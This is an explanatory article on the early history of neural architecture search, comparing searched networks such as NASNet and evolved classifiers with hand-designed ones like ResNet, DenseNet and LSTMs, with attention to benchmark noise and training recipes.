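# What massively parallel neural architecture search achieved compared with human design

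## What architecture search is and how its results are measured

Neural architecture search is the automatic design of neural networks. A program proposes layouts for a network, trains and measures them, and returns the one that did best. The idea is decades old, but according to *Neural Architecture Search* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2019), it became a mainstream research topic only after Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google ran a search on 800 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which most neural networks train. Until then, researchers had improved networks mostly by hand, with each group building on what earlier groups had found. Whether hundreds of machines trying designs in parallel could do what those researchers did in sequence depends a good deal on what people had already decided before the search began, and on how far one can trust a small difference between two test scores.

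### An architecture and the space around it

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of an image, into an output, such as the label "cat", through a series of simple operations. Many of these operations contain weights, which are numbers that training adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. The architecture is the network's operations and the connections between them, which stay fixed while the weights change. *A Survey on Neural Architecture Search* (Wistuba, Rawat and Pedapati, 2019) describes it as a graph in which each node has an operation and a list of earlier nodes that supply its input. Listing both for every node specifies the whole architecture.

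An image classifier might have four layers. Layer 1 is a convolution, which slides a small filter over the image and records how strongly each patch matches it. Layers 2 and 4 are also convolutions, and layer 3 is a pooling operation, which replaces each small patch of values with its largest value. After layer 4, a final step picks the label. This network is a chain because each layer reads only from the one before. If layer 3 also reads the output of layer 1 directly, that extra link is called a skip connection, and the same four operations now form a different architecture.

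If each of the four layers in this toy example can be a 3×3 convolution, a 5×5 convolution or pooling, there are 3⁴ = 81 possible chains. Three skip connections are possible (from layer 1 to 3, 1 to 4 and 2 to 4), and each can be present or absent, which makes 81 × 2³ = 648 architectures. With ten layers, the same rules allow 3¹⁰ × 2³⁶, or about 4 × 10¹⁵. The spaces that researchers commonly search range from a few thousand architectures to more than 10²⁰, according to *Neural Architecture Search* (White, Safari and colleagues, 2022).

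### The three parts of a search

Elsken and colleagues divide a search into three parts: a search space, a search method and a way of measuring candidates.

The search space is the set of architectures that the search can choose from. People define it in advance, usually using pieces of networks that they already know work. This makes good designs easier to find, but it also introduces what Elsken and colleagues call a human bias, which may rule out building blocks that nobody has thought of yet. White and colleagues describe the same choice as a trade-off. A search finds something good sooner in a small space with many hand-picked decisions, but a longer search in a large space of primitive operations could find something new.

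The search method decides which candidates to try. In reinforcement learning, a second network (the controller) proposes candidates and receives a reward for their accuracy. An evolutionary search copies good candidates with small random changes and discards others. Evolution is the older approach. In 1989, Miller and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to propose architectures and gradient-based training to set their weights. Much of the work that followed, known as neuroevolution, evolved the weights as well. On tasks with labeled examples, evolving the weights does not work as well as gradient training once a network has millions of them, so recent evolutionary searches have returned to evolving only the architecture and training the weights with gradients, as Miller did.

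Then the search has to measure its candidates. The straightforward way is to train each one and test it on examples held back from training. White and colleagues write the whole problem as

$$\min_{a \in A} L_{val}(w^*(a), a) \quad \text{where} \quad w^*(a) = \operatorname{argmin}_w L_{train}(w, a)$$

The right-hand side is ordinary training, which finds the weights *w\** that give a particular architecture *a* the lowest loss (a measure of error) on the training data. The left-hand side is the search, which looks in the space *A* for the architecture whose trained version has the lowest loss on separate validation data. Each comparison on the left therefore requires a complete training run on the right, which is why early searches needed so much hardware. Many searches reduce this computation with a proxy task, a smaller or shorter training job used to predict how a candidate will do on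 the real one.

Random search ignores the results of earlier trials. In 2012 Bergstra and Bengio showed that random trials find good hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, which people choose before training starts) in fewer runs than a regular grid of trials does. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (Lindauer and Hutter, 2019) distinguishes random search from random sampling. Random sampling draws one architecture from the search space and returns it without measuring anything, so it takes almost no computation and its expected score is the average over the whole space. Random search draws many architectures, measures each of them and keeps the best.

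The two baselines test different things, and both later proved strong. If randomly sampled architectures score well, the credit goes to the people who designed the search space and the training procedure. A search method has to beat random search, given the same space and computing budget, before anyone can credit the method itself with an improvement.

### Three benchmarks

Nearly all of the early comparisons between searched and hand-designed networks rest on three datasets.

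CIFAR-10 is a set of 60,000 color images, each 32×32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and trucks. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* gives the standard split as 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. The usual measure is the error rate, the percentage of test images that the network labels wrongly, so a tenth of a percentage point is ten images.

ImageNet is much larger, with over 15 million labeled photographs. Researchers normally use the subset from its annual competition, which has 1,000 classes, about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the network's first guess is right. The competition ranked entries by top-5 error, the share of images whose true label is missing from the network's five best guesses. Here too, the score depends on how the network is tested. The 152-layer network in *Deep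 Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) had a top-1 error of 21.43% with predictions averaged over ten crops of each image, and 19.38% with predictions averaged over several image sizes instead.

Penn Treebank is a collection of English text on which a network learns to predict the next word. Its predictions are scored by perplexity, where lower is better. *Zoneout* (2016) defines perplexity as the exponentiated negative log-likelihood. In practice, one averages the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to each actual next word, then takes the exponential. A network that gave every correct word a probability of 1/80 would have a perplexity of 80. One that gave equal probability to every word in the 10,000-word vocabulary would have a perplexity of 10,000.

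Zoph and Le used CIFAR-10 and Penn Treebank in their first search. Lindauer and Hutter found that the same two datasets were still dominant more than 300 papers later, and compared this to developing a method on a training set of two samples and then testing it on the same two.

### The hand-designed line up to 2016

The modern line of image networks starts with AlexNet, built in 2012 by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton. It had eight layers with weights and trained for five to six days on two GPUs. It used the activation function max(0, *x*), which made training several times faster, and dropout, which sets randomly chosen outputs to zero during training so that units do not rely too heavily on one another. In the ImageNet competition it reached a top-5 error of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Its designers later argued in *ImageNet Classification with Deep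 Convolutional Neural Networks* that careful hand-engineering of visual features scales less well than a general learning procedure with enough data and computation. Architecture search extends this argument to the design of the network itself, which people still did by hand.

VGG, introduced in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014), increased depth to 16 to 19 layers, almost all with 3×3 filters. Three 3×3 layers in a row cover the same 7×7 patch as one layer with 7×7 filters. With *C* input and output channels, the three layers need 3 × 3²*C*² = 27*C*² weights, while the single layer needs 49*C*². The three layers also apply three activation functions instead of one.

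Inception, introduced the same month in *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014), ran filters of several sizes in parallel on the same input and joined their outputs, with 1×1 convolutions in front to reduce computation. The competition version used a twelfth as many parameters as AlexNet. The design began as a case study in which Szegedy imitated by hand what an algorithm for constructing networks might produce. The team was cautious about what the design's success proved, writing that the most convincing evidence for their design principles would be an automated system that achieved similar gains in other domains.

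Kaiming He and colleagues designed ResNet after finding that plain networks in the style of VGG did worse when they were deeper. On ImageNet, the top-1 error was 27.94% with 18 layers and 28.54% with 34. The deeper network also did worse on its own training images, so overfitting could not be the reason. In principle the extra layers could have copied their input unchanged and done no harm, but training did not find that solution. ResNet therefore makes copying the default. Each block uses a skip connection, which has no weights, to add its input to a learned correction, so that it outputs *F*(*x*) + *x*. This change reduced the 34-layer network's error to 25.03%, and a combination of several ResNets won the 2015 ImageNet competition with a top-5 error of 3.57%.

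*Densely Connected Convolutional Networks* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2016) extended the skip connection. Each layer in a DenseNet receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block, concatenated rather than added as in a ResNet. The best version had an error of 3.46% on CIFAR-10, compared with 6.61% for a 110-layer ResNet eight months earlier.

The standard hand-designed network for text was the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published in 1997. It reads one word at a time and carries a memory from step to step. Learned gates control what the memory keeps, takes in and passes on, so the network can retain information over many words.

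### Why a few tenths of a point may mean nothing

Suppose a search finds a network with 3.6% error on CIFAR-10, and the best hand-designed network has 3.8%. The test set has 10,000 images, so the two differ by 20 images. At an error rate near 4%, a test set of that size gives a sampling error of about 0.2 points, which is as large as the difference between the networks.

Training is also random, because the starting weights and the order of the examples depend on a random seed. When He and colleagues trained their 110-layer ResNet five times, the best run had 6.43% error and the average was 6.61%, with a standard deviation of 0.16 points. Both figures appeared in later work. Huang and colleagues listed the average in their comparison, next to the 6.41% that another group obtained with the same network.

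Picard (2021), in *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained one small network on CIFAR-10 with 500 random seeds and found accuracies near 90.5% as common as accuracies near 91.0%. Accuracy varied less on ImageNet. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that Picard's results for a 50-layer ResNet had a standard deviation of 0.1 points, with half a point between the best and worst of 50 seeds. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, tested whether seeds with higher scores produce better networks. His CIFAR-10 setup averaged 94.42% accuracy, and some seeds passed 95%. He split the test images into two halves and found that seeds that did well on one half did no better than average on the other, so their higher scores came from how well the networks happened to suit particular test images.

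Chance variation in scores matters more for a search than for a person with one design, because a search picks the best of many. If a thousand equally good candidates had scores that varied as widely as those of the 110-layer ResNet, the top score would beat the average by about half a point from chance alone. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the winner on validation images, then retraining it from scratch several times and reporting its average score on test images that were not used in the choice.

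A better training recipe, meaning everything about how a network trains apart from its architecture, can produce larger differences than that, and these gains are real. Huang and colleagues compared 110-layer ResNets with the same finished architecture on CIFAR-10. The error was 13.63% when the network trained on the original images only, 6.41% when shifted and mirrored copies were added, and 5.23% when training also skipped layers at random, a technique called stochastic depth.

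Lindauer and Hutter cite an experiment by Yang and colleagues in one popular search space, where a bundle of recipe changes raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by 3 points, while choosing the best architecture raised it by less than 1. The bundle included making the network wider, which could fairly be counted as a change to the architecture, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the two effects. Even so, a searched network with a new recipe is not comparable to a hand-designed network with an old one.

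Text models show the same thing. In *An Efficient Hardware-Oriented Dropout Algorithm* (2019), a two-layer LSTM on Penn Treebank had a test perplexity of 757.67 without dropout and 88.99 with it. The gap is extreme because the network without dropout had badly overfitted. Differences between well-tuned models are smaller. Zaremba, Sutskever and Vinyals worked out a way to use dropout in LSTMs and reached 78.4 in *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization* (2014). Gal and Ghahramani lowered that to 73.4 with a different form of dropout, again in an LSTM, in *A Theoretically Grounded Application of Dropout in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015).

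### Width and serial depth

Width and serial depth help compare a search with a series of human ideas. Width is the number of candidates trained at once. Serial depth is the number of training rounds that must run one after another because each needs the results of the previous round.

In random search, no trial depends on any other, so with enough machines the whole search takes only as long as its slowest training run. An evolutionary search cannot finish that fast, because each new candidate is an altered copy of a parent that has already been evaluated and selected. If each copy introduces one change, a design fifty changes away from the starting point takes at least fifty rounds. More machines allow more candidates per round but don't reduce the number of rounds. Running trials in parallel also saves time but not computation. Lindauer and Hutter insist that anyone who runs *k* searches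 in parallel and keeps the best result should report *k* times the computation of one search, including the computation used to check the *k* finalists.

By these measures, the line of hand-designed networks looks deep. DenseNet drew on the finding, from stochastic depth, that a ResNet can still learn well when many of its layers are dropped during training, which could be discovered only after ResNets existed. ResNet addressed a problem that appeared only when people trained deeper VGG-style networks, and a single VGG network took two to three weeks to train on four GPUs. The width of the human search is much harder to estimate, because researchers publish the designs that worked and seldom count the ones they discarded.

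## The first large searches, 2016 to 2017

A list of settings, such as the filter size and number of filters in each layer, can describe a neural network. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) reasoned that a network of the kind that generates text one word at a time could also generate such a list one setting at a time. If the network described by each list were built and trained, the first network could use its accuracy as feedback to learn to generate better lists.

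### How the controller works

The controller, which wrote the candidate designs, was a small LSTM with two layers of 35 units. For each layer of a candidate network, it produced a series of tokens, one each for the filter height, the filter width, the stride (how far the filter moves between positions) and the number of filters. At each step it assigned a probability to every option, sampled one, and used the result as input for the next step, so its choices for the first layer could influence those for the tenth. To place skip connections, it computed a separate probability for each earlier layer and sampled whether to connect to it.

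In the simplest of the image searches, the controller chose filter heights and widths from 1, 3, 5 and 7, and the number of filters from 24, 36, 48 and 64. That gives 64 settings per layer. A 15-layer network also has 105 pairs of layers that a link could join, so there are 64¹⁵ × 2¹⁰⁵, or about 5 × 10⁵⁸, possible descriptions of a network that deep. The controller generated 12,800 descriptions in the whole search. Candidates began with 6 layers, and Zoph and Le increased the depth by two layers after every 1,600 samples.

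Zoph and Le trained each candidate from scratch on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs, or passes through the training images, and set aside 5,000 of the 50,000 training images for validation. The reward was the highest validation accuracy from the last five epochs, cubed. Cubing gives more weight to gains at high accuracy, so going from 90% to 91% adds 0.025 to the reward, while going from 50% to 51% adds only 0.008.

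The remaining step is to improve the controller. Ordinary gradient training does not work here, because a design choice is all or nothing and nobody can compute how accuracy would respond to a slightly larger dose of "5×5 filter". Zoph and Le used REINFORCE, a rule that Ronald Williams published in 1992, which needs only the reward itself. For a batch of *m* candidates, each described by *T* choices, the update to the controller's weights θ follows

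$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_{\theta} \log P(a_t | a_{(t-1):1}; \theta)\,(R_k - b)$$

Here *P* is the probability that the controller gave to choice *a_t* given its earlier choices, and moving the controller's weights along the gradient of log *P* makes that choice more likely. *R_k* is the reward of candidate *k*, and the baseline *b* is a moving average of earlier candidates' performance. With a baseline of 0.70, a candidate with 90% accuracy has a reward of 0.729, so the update makes all of its choices slightly more likely. A candidate with 85% accuracy has a reward of 0.614, so all of its choices become less likely.

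Without the baseline *b*, every reward would be positive, and the controller would reinforce bad candidates too, though less strongly than good ones. Subtracting *b* makes individual updates much less noisy. It doesn't change the average update, because the probabilities of the options always sum to 1, so a constant reward cancels out across them.

The controller's updates are still noisy because each network receives only a single score. A poor filter size in an otherwise good candidate is reinforced as much as the choices around it, and it can be identified as poor only by comparing many candidates. This is one reason the method needed thousands of trials. To run them in a reasonable time, Zoph and Le used 100 copies of the controller, each training 8 candidates at once, so that 800 networks trained simultaneously on 800 GPUs. When a copy's 8 candidates finished, it sent its update to a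 central store of shared weights without waiting for the other copies. Each GPU trained about 16 candidates during the search.

### The image result and what people added to it

The best network Zoph and Le found by search had an error of 3.65% on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.74% for a DenseNet, a hand-designed network from a few months earlier. Their paper also reports intermediate results, which make it easier to see where the improvement came from.

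| Network | Parameters | CIFAR-10 error |
|---|---|---|
| Searched, no strides or pooling | 4.2M | 5.50% |
| Searched, controller also picks strides | 2.5M | 6.01% |
| Searched, pooling layers fixed by hand | 7.1M | 4.47% |
| The same, with 40 more filters per layer | 37.4M | 3.65% |
| Wide ResNet, 28 layers | 36.5M | 4.17% |
| DenseNet, small | 7.0M | 4.10% |
| DenseNet, large | 27.2M | 3.74% |
| DenseNet with 1×1 convolutions | 25.6M | 3.46% |

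Letting the controller choose the strides made the search space larger and the result slightly worse. The error fell when people made more of the design decisions. For the third search, Zoph and Le placed two pooling layers themselves, at layers 13 and 24. They had the controller predict only 13 units, each a block of three fully interconnected layers, and gave it a smaller range of filter counts. This produced a 39-layer network with 4.47% error. After the search, they added 40 filters to every layer, which lowered the error to 3.65%.

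People also chose much of the training procedure. The candidates trained with settings from the DenseNet paper. After the search, Zoph and Le ran a small grid search over the learning rate, the weight decay, a constant in the normalization layers and the point at which the learning rate drops, then trained the best model until it stopped improving. The abstract describes the search as "starting from scratch", which is true of the controller's weights but overstated for the procedure as a whole.

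The searched network beat the large DenseNet by 0.09 points, or nine test images, which is well within the sampling error. Google's research site still carries an earlier abstract, Zoph (2017), *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, with a best error of 3.84%, which is 0.1 points worse than the record instead of slightly better. The searched network had over a third more parameters than the large DenseNet, though it ran 1.05 times as fast. Before the extra filters were added, it had almost exactly as many parameters as the small DenseNet and a higher error, 4.47% against 4.10%.

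Another DenseNet, with 3.46% error, was better than anything the search found. Zoph and Le replied that this version uses 1×1 convolutions to reduce its number of parameters, which they had not done, "so it is not an exact comparison". The objection is partly fair, because a comparison of search methods should hold such techniques constant. But 1×1 convolutions were a well-known human idea by then (Inception had them in 2014), and the search could not have used them in the same way unless someone had added that option.

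Zoph and Le took the 15-layer network from the first search and changed its skip connections by hand. Removing all of them raised the error from 5.50% to 7.97%, while connecting every layer to every other raised it only to 5.56%. So skip connections mattered a great deal, and the controller had learned to use them, but with the pattern it chose from 2¹⁰⁵ possibilities, the network classified only six more test images correctly than it did with every layer connected.

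Still, a program that started with no information about images had produced a network in the same class as the best that specialists had designed. A year later, *AutoML for large scale image classification and object detection* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues at Google, 2017) described the searched networks as on par with those of human experts, but limited to small academic datasets.

### What it cost

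Zoph and Le gave the number of GPUs but not the number of days. A footnote in the group's next paper, *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017), puts the earlier search at 800 GPUs for 28 days, "resulting in 22,400 GPU-hours". The unit should be GPU-days, since 800 × 28 = 22,400, and the same search would have taken 61 years on one of those GPUs. The survey *AutoML* (2019) has the correct unit and identifies the GPUs as Nvidia K40s.

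This comes to 1.75 GPU-days for each of the 12,800 candidates, which is a lot for 50 epochs on small images. The footnote does not break down the 28 days, so they may cover more than one of the three image searches.

Reinforcement learning did not by itself require this much computation. Bowen Baker and colleagues published a search called MetaQNN at about the same time. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning-based Neural Architecture Search* (2024) reports that MetaQNN ran for 8 to 10 days on 10 GPUs. That is 80 to 100 GPU-days, less than a two-hundredth of what Zoph and Le used. MetaQNN's best network had an error of 6.9% on CIFAR-10, nearly twice that of Zoph and Le's. The two searches used different search spaces and finishing steps, so nobody can say how much of the gap came from the extra hardware.

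### The text result, and the retuned LSTM

Zoph and Le's second search was for a recurrent cell, the unit that a text network applies at every word. The simplest such cell multiplies the current word and the previous state each by its own set of weights, adds the results and applies one activation function. An LSTM chains together more steps of this kind. The controller filled in a fixed tree of steps, choosing at each node whether to add or multiply two inputs and which of four activation functions to apply. It then chose where a memory variable, which Zoph and Le took from the LSTM, should enter and leave the tree.

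The tree had eight pairs of inputs at its base, which allowed about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible cells. The search could evaluate 15,000 of them. This time it trained 400 candidates at once, for 35 epochs each, on CPUs instead of GPUs. The reward was a constant divided by the square of the validation perplexity.

The best cell reached a perplexity of 62.4 on Penn Treebank, in a network with 54 million parameters. The previous best in the paper's table was 66.0, from a hand-designed recurrent highway network with 24 million parameters. A version of the searched network with 25 million parameters reached 64.0, so the gain at similar size was about two points.

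There was other evidence that the search had worked. The controller did better than random search in the same space, both in its best cell and in the average of its top cells. The cell also brought small gains on tasks it had not been selected for, and these were harder to explain away than the headline number. In predicting text one character at a time, it needed 1.228 bits per character, against 1.243 for an LSTM of the same size that Zoph and Le trained. In Google's translation system, it raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, by 0.5 points without any retuning.

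The baseline was the weak point of the headline number. After the search, Zoph and Le tuned the learning rate, initial weights, dropout rates and learning-rate schedule for their cell, but the LSTM scores they compared it with came from other people's papers. Stephen Merity and colleagues objected in *Revisiting Activation Regularization for Language RNNs* (2017) that no LSTM had gone through the same tuning, which might account for much of the improvement. Without that tuning, their own largest LSTM was only about 3 points behind.

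*On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) compared the LSTM, the recurrent highway network and the searched cell under equal conditions, which earlier work had not done. All three had the same parameter budgets, 10 or 24 million on Penn Treebank, and the same automatic tuner, Google's Vizier, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to propose the next settings. Vizier controlled the learning rate, the weight decay, several dropout rates and how parameters were divided between the word vectors and the recurrent cell. Even with so few settings, the tuner took thousands of training runs to converge.

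| Cell | Penn Treebank, 10M | Penn Treebank, 24M | Wikitext-2, 24M |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, one layer | 59.6 | 59.5 | 65.9 |
| LSTM, four layers | 60.1 | 58.3 | 67.6 |
| Recurrent highway network | 63.5 | 62.2 | 75.6 |
| Searched cell, one layer | 62.7 | 59.7 | 69.8 |

An LSTM, a design from 1997, now had a perplexity of 58.3 with 24 million parameters, less than half as many as the network that had reached 62.4. Merity, Keskar and Socher independently got a similar result in *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017), where a three-layer LSTM with the same number of parameters reached 57.3.

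How much this weakens the case for the searched cell depends on the comparison. Melis and colleagues retrained their best models with different seeds and concluded that a gap of 1.0 is robust on these datasets. By that standard, the four-layer LSTM beats the searched cell at 24 million parameters, but they tested the searched cell on Penn Treebank with only one layer. Against a one-layer LSTM of the same size, the difference is 0.2, well below that threshold. At 10 million parameters, the one-layer LSTM is clearly ahead, by 3.1.

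The searched cell also did worse than the LSTM on the other datasets. On Wikitext-2, which is about twice the size of Penn Treebank, it trailed the one-layer LSTM by 3.9 points. On Enwik8, where four-layer versions of both networks predicted Wikipedia text character by character, it needed 1.40 bits per character against the LSTM's 1.31 with 27 million parameters, and 1.33 against 1.30 with 46 million. Melis and colleagues suspected that the search had overfitted the cell's design to Penn Treebank, but they wanted results from deeper versions on Wikitext-2 before concluding that. Their suspicion is reasonable, because the search had compared 15,000 cells on one small validation set.

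They also allowed that their setup might favor LSTMs. They thought that the three cells have similar capacity, and that most published differences between cells come from how easy they are to train and how well people regularize them. The evidence no longer supported the claim that search had found a better cell than the LSTM, only that a search over additions, multiplications and four activation functions can find one roughly as good on the dataset used for the search.

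Many automatic trials produced a large gain on Penn Treebank, mostly by improving the training recipe rather than the architecture, so the retuned LSTM's result was not a case of hand design defeating automation. Its perplexity was 20 points lower than the 78.4 of Zaremba's large LSTM from 2014. People supplied some of that gain. For example, using one table of word vectors for both input and output lowered perplexity by about 5 points. But the tuner tried about 1,500 combinations of settings for the four-layer LSTM alone.

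### Evolution from a single layer

Zoph and Le had given their controller a fairly narrow set of choices. Esteban Real and colleagues at Google wanted to see how well a search could do with almost nothing decided in advance. In *Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers* (2017), they evolved a population of 1,000 networks on CIFAR-10, each starting with a single layer and no convolutions.

The procedure needs no controller. Some 250 workers run independently. A worker picks two networks at random from the population, compares their validation accuracy and deletes the worse one. It copies the better one, makes one random change to the copy, trains it, measures it and puts it back. The possible changes, or mutations, are of these kinds:

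- insert a convolution at a random place, or remove one
- add or remove a skip connection between two layers
- change a layer's filter size, stride or number of channels
- change the learning rate
- leave the network as it is and train it for longer, or reset its weights.

The search had no fixed depth and almost no limits on numerical values. Human knowledge entered through the list of mutations, which included inserting convolutions and skip connections, so the search did not have to invent them. The search determined how many to use and where to put them, and nobody changed the result afterwards. The final network was already trained and ready for testing.

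Weight inheritance made that possible. A copy kept its parent's trained weights in every layer whose shape had not changed, so if a mutation altered one filter size, only that layer had to start again. Each round of training was too short to train a large network from scratch, but a network with many ancestors had in effect been trained during all of their rounds as well. When the team switched inheritance off, accuracy reached only 92.2%.

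The best run reached 94.6% accuracy, and the average over repeated runs was 94.1%. The *AutoML* survey reports that the search used 2,500 GPU-days on 250 GPUs, implying about ten days of running time and a ninth of the compute of Zoph and Le's search. Starting from a single layer, evolution had produced networks more accurate than the 110-layer ResNet of late 2015, which had an average error of 6.61%.

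The evolved network had not caught up with the best hand-designed networks of the day. Real's team listed DenseNet at 96.7% accuracy (its designers' own error of 3.46% would make it 96.5%) and a Wide ResNet at 96.0%. The Wide ResNet is the more telling comparison, because the mutations could have built that network but evolution did not find it. Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018) presented a better evolved network the next year in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, where they wrote that earlier evolved image classifiers had "remained inferior to human-crafted ones".

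### Why random search failed here

The 2017 team also ran a control without selection. Workers copied and deleted networks at random, regardless of accuracy, but mutated and trained them as before. The best network from this random search classified 87.3% of the test images correctly, compared with 94.6% for the evolved network.

The search space explains the size of this gap. A population of one-layer networks needs many useful mutations before it contains a good network, and mutations can remove layers as well as add them. Without selection, lineages that improve are no more likely to survive than the others. Most of the networks in the control stayed small and did poorly.

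In a hypothetical case, a good network is ten helpful mutations away and one mutation in ten is helpful. A blind sequence of ten mutations would succeed once in ten billion tries, while a search that tests each mutation and keeps the helpful ones would need to test only about a hundred. Real evolution is messier, since mutations interact and noise in the accuracy score can lead the search to keep the wrong one, but it gains the same advantage from keeping partial progress.

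Random search does much better when people have already built helpful changes into the search space. If every architecture in the space is a sensible stack of convolutions with sensible links, a random draw already includes most of those changes, and the search only has to settle the details. Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) later searched an even more open space in *AutoML-Zero*, evolving programs from basic mathematical operations. They observed that researchers had built the usual search spaces to be "dense with good solutions", which makes the search method less important. In the *AutoML-Zero* space, an algorithm that could learn even a trivial task might be as rare as one in 10¹².

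So the 7-point gap is good evidence that selection works, although evolution fell short of hand design in that search space. After the first evolution paper, Google's researchers restricted the search by fixing the network's large-scale structure and leaving only the details open. Google Research's *Using Evolutionary AutoML to Discover Neural Network Architectures* (2018) compares this to building a house after ruling out large-scale errors, "such as putting the wall above the roof".

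## Cell searches and the ImageNet records of 2017 and 2018

Google's evolution team adopted the fixed structure from Barret Zoph, Vijay Vasudevan, Jonathon Shlens and Quoc Le, who wanted to take architecture search from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet. Zoph and colleagues wrote when they announced the result that running their existing method directly on ImageNet would have taken many months. They had noticed that Inception, ResNet and other successful networks repeat one small pattern of layers many times, so they let the controller design only the pattern, which they called a cell, and stacked the copies themselves.

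### The NASNet search space

A network in this space has two kinds of cell. A normal cell returns an output with the same height and width as its input. A reduction cell halves both, and the number of filters then doubles. All normal cells share one design and all reduction cells share another, but each cell learns its own weights. Zoph and colleagues chose the order of the cells, the number of normal cells between reduction cells, and the initial number of filters by hand.

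Each cell consists of five blocks. A block takes two inputs, applies an operation to each and combines the results, so the controller describes it with five choices:

1. the first input
2. the second input
3. the operation on the first input
4. the operation on the second input
5. whether to add the two results or concatenate them.

The first block can read the outputs of the two preceding cells. Suppose the controller picks the latest cell's output, *x*, for both inputs. It then picks a 3×3 convolution for one, the identity, which copies its input unchanged, for the other, and addition to combine the results. The block computes *F*(*x*) + *x*, which is the skip connection from ResNet. The second block can also read the first block's output, so it has three possible inputs, and the fifth block has six. The cell's output is the concatenation of all block outputs that no later block uses.

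The 13 available operations are the identity, four kinds of pooling and eight kinds of convolution. Three of the convolutions are separable, which means they filter each channel on its own and then mix the channels with a 1×1 convolution. Zoph and colleagues picked these operations because they were common in published convolutional networks. Before the main search, they also ran smaller experiments to decide on the search space, and based on the results they applied every separable convolution twice in a row.

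With these choices, good structures are easy to find by chance. There are 2 × 2 × 13 × 13 × 2 = 1,352 ways to fill in the first block, and 32 of them add an input to a convolution of the same input. A controller choosing at random would produce a ResNet-style block about once in 42 tries. In the evolution experiment that began with single layers, the same structure had to arise through separate mutations.

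Liu, Zoph and colleagues (2017) report in *Progressive Neural Architecture Search* that the whole space contains about 10²⁸ architectures, and that the reinforcement-learning search never used five of the 13 operations and never chose concatenation. They dropped those options and used a single cell design for both purposes, which left about 10¹² distinct cells. Their best network was as accurate as NASNet.

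The NASNet space became the most widely used in the field, and Wistuba and colleagues presume this is because its restrictions favor good networks. Elsken and colleagues warn, however, that someone who searches only for a cell may end up engineering the rest of the network by hand.

### From small images to large ones

A cell can process images of any size, and adding more copies makes a network deeper without changing the cell's design. Zoph and colleagues could therefore search with small networks on CIFAR-10 and build large ImageNet networks from the best cells. They trained all the ImageNet networks' weights from scratch.

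During the search, each candidate trained for 20 epochs on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, so it processed 900,000 images in all. One epoch on ImageNet covers about 1.28 million images, and at 299×299 each has 87 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image. One ImageNet epoch would therefore involve over 120 times as many pixels as a candidate's entire training run.

The search trained 20,000 candidates in about four days. The paper's main text gives 500 GPUs and its appendix gives 450, so the search used 1,800 to 2,000 GPU-days, or about a tenth of a GPU-day per candidate. The earlier 800-GPU search had used 22,400 GPU-days. Some of the reduction came from faster chips, and Zoph and colleagues estimated that the new procedure was about seven times as efficient. However, these figures cover one search, and the three networks they named came from their "best three searches", which used slightly different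 search spaces. If all three searches were the same size, the project used at least 5,400 GPU-days.

The new search trained 450 candidates at once, so 20,000 candidates amount to about 44 rounds, compared with 16 rounds of 800 in the first search. Its controller learned by proximal policy optimization, a newer rule that Zoph and colleagues found faster and more stable than REINFORCE.

Twenty epochs of training on small images gave only a rough ranking, so the team trained the top 250 candidates to convergence before choosing one. Liu and colleagues report that the chosen cell, NASNet-A, had been 70th in the first ranking. By their count of training examples, this second stage used about a sixth of the total computation.

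### NASNet against the hand-designed networks of 2017

On CIFAR-10, the large NASNet-A set a record with an error of 2.40%, averaged over five runs. The previous record was 2.56%, from a hand-designed residual network called Shake-Shake. Both used cutout, a kind of data augmentation that blanks out a random square in each training image.

| Network | Parameters | Error without cutout | Error with cutout |
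|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet-A, small | 3.3M | 3.41% | 2.65% |
| NASNet-A, large | 27.6M | 2.97% | 2.40% |
| Shake-Shake | 26.2M | 2.86% | 2.56% |

Without cutout, the hand-designed network was ahead. The two gaps are 16 and 11 test images, and the sampling error at this accuracy is about 15 images, so the CIFAR-10 results don't show which design is better. NASNet was also trained with a new regularization method, ScheduledDropPath, which randomly switches off connections inside the cells, more often as training goes on. Zoph and colleagues found that it improved their networks significantly.

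The ImageNet result is more informative. The largest NASNet-A reached 82.7% top-1 accuracy, 1.2 points above the best published hand-designed network. SENet, a hand-designed network from a then-recent preprint, *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2017), had the same accuracy, and a group of SENets had won that year's ImageNet competition. The NASNet paper's abstract calls the 1.2 points a gain over "the best human-invented architectures".

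SENet adds a small unit to an existing design. The unit averages each channel over the whole image and passes the averages through two small layers, which produce a number between 0 and 1 for every channel. It then multiplies each channel by its number, so the network can emphasize the channels that matter for a particular image. In a 50-layer ResNet, these units increased computation by 0.26% and reduced top-1 error from 24.80% to 23.29%. The NASNet search could not have produced this unit, because its available operations did not include an average over the whole image, and its blocks could add or concatenate two results but not multiply them.

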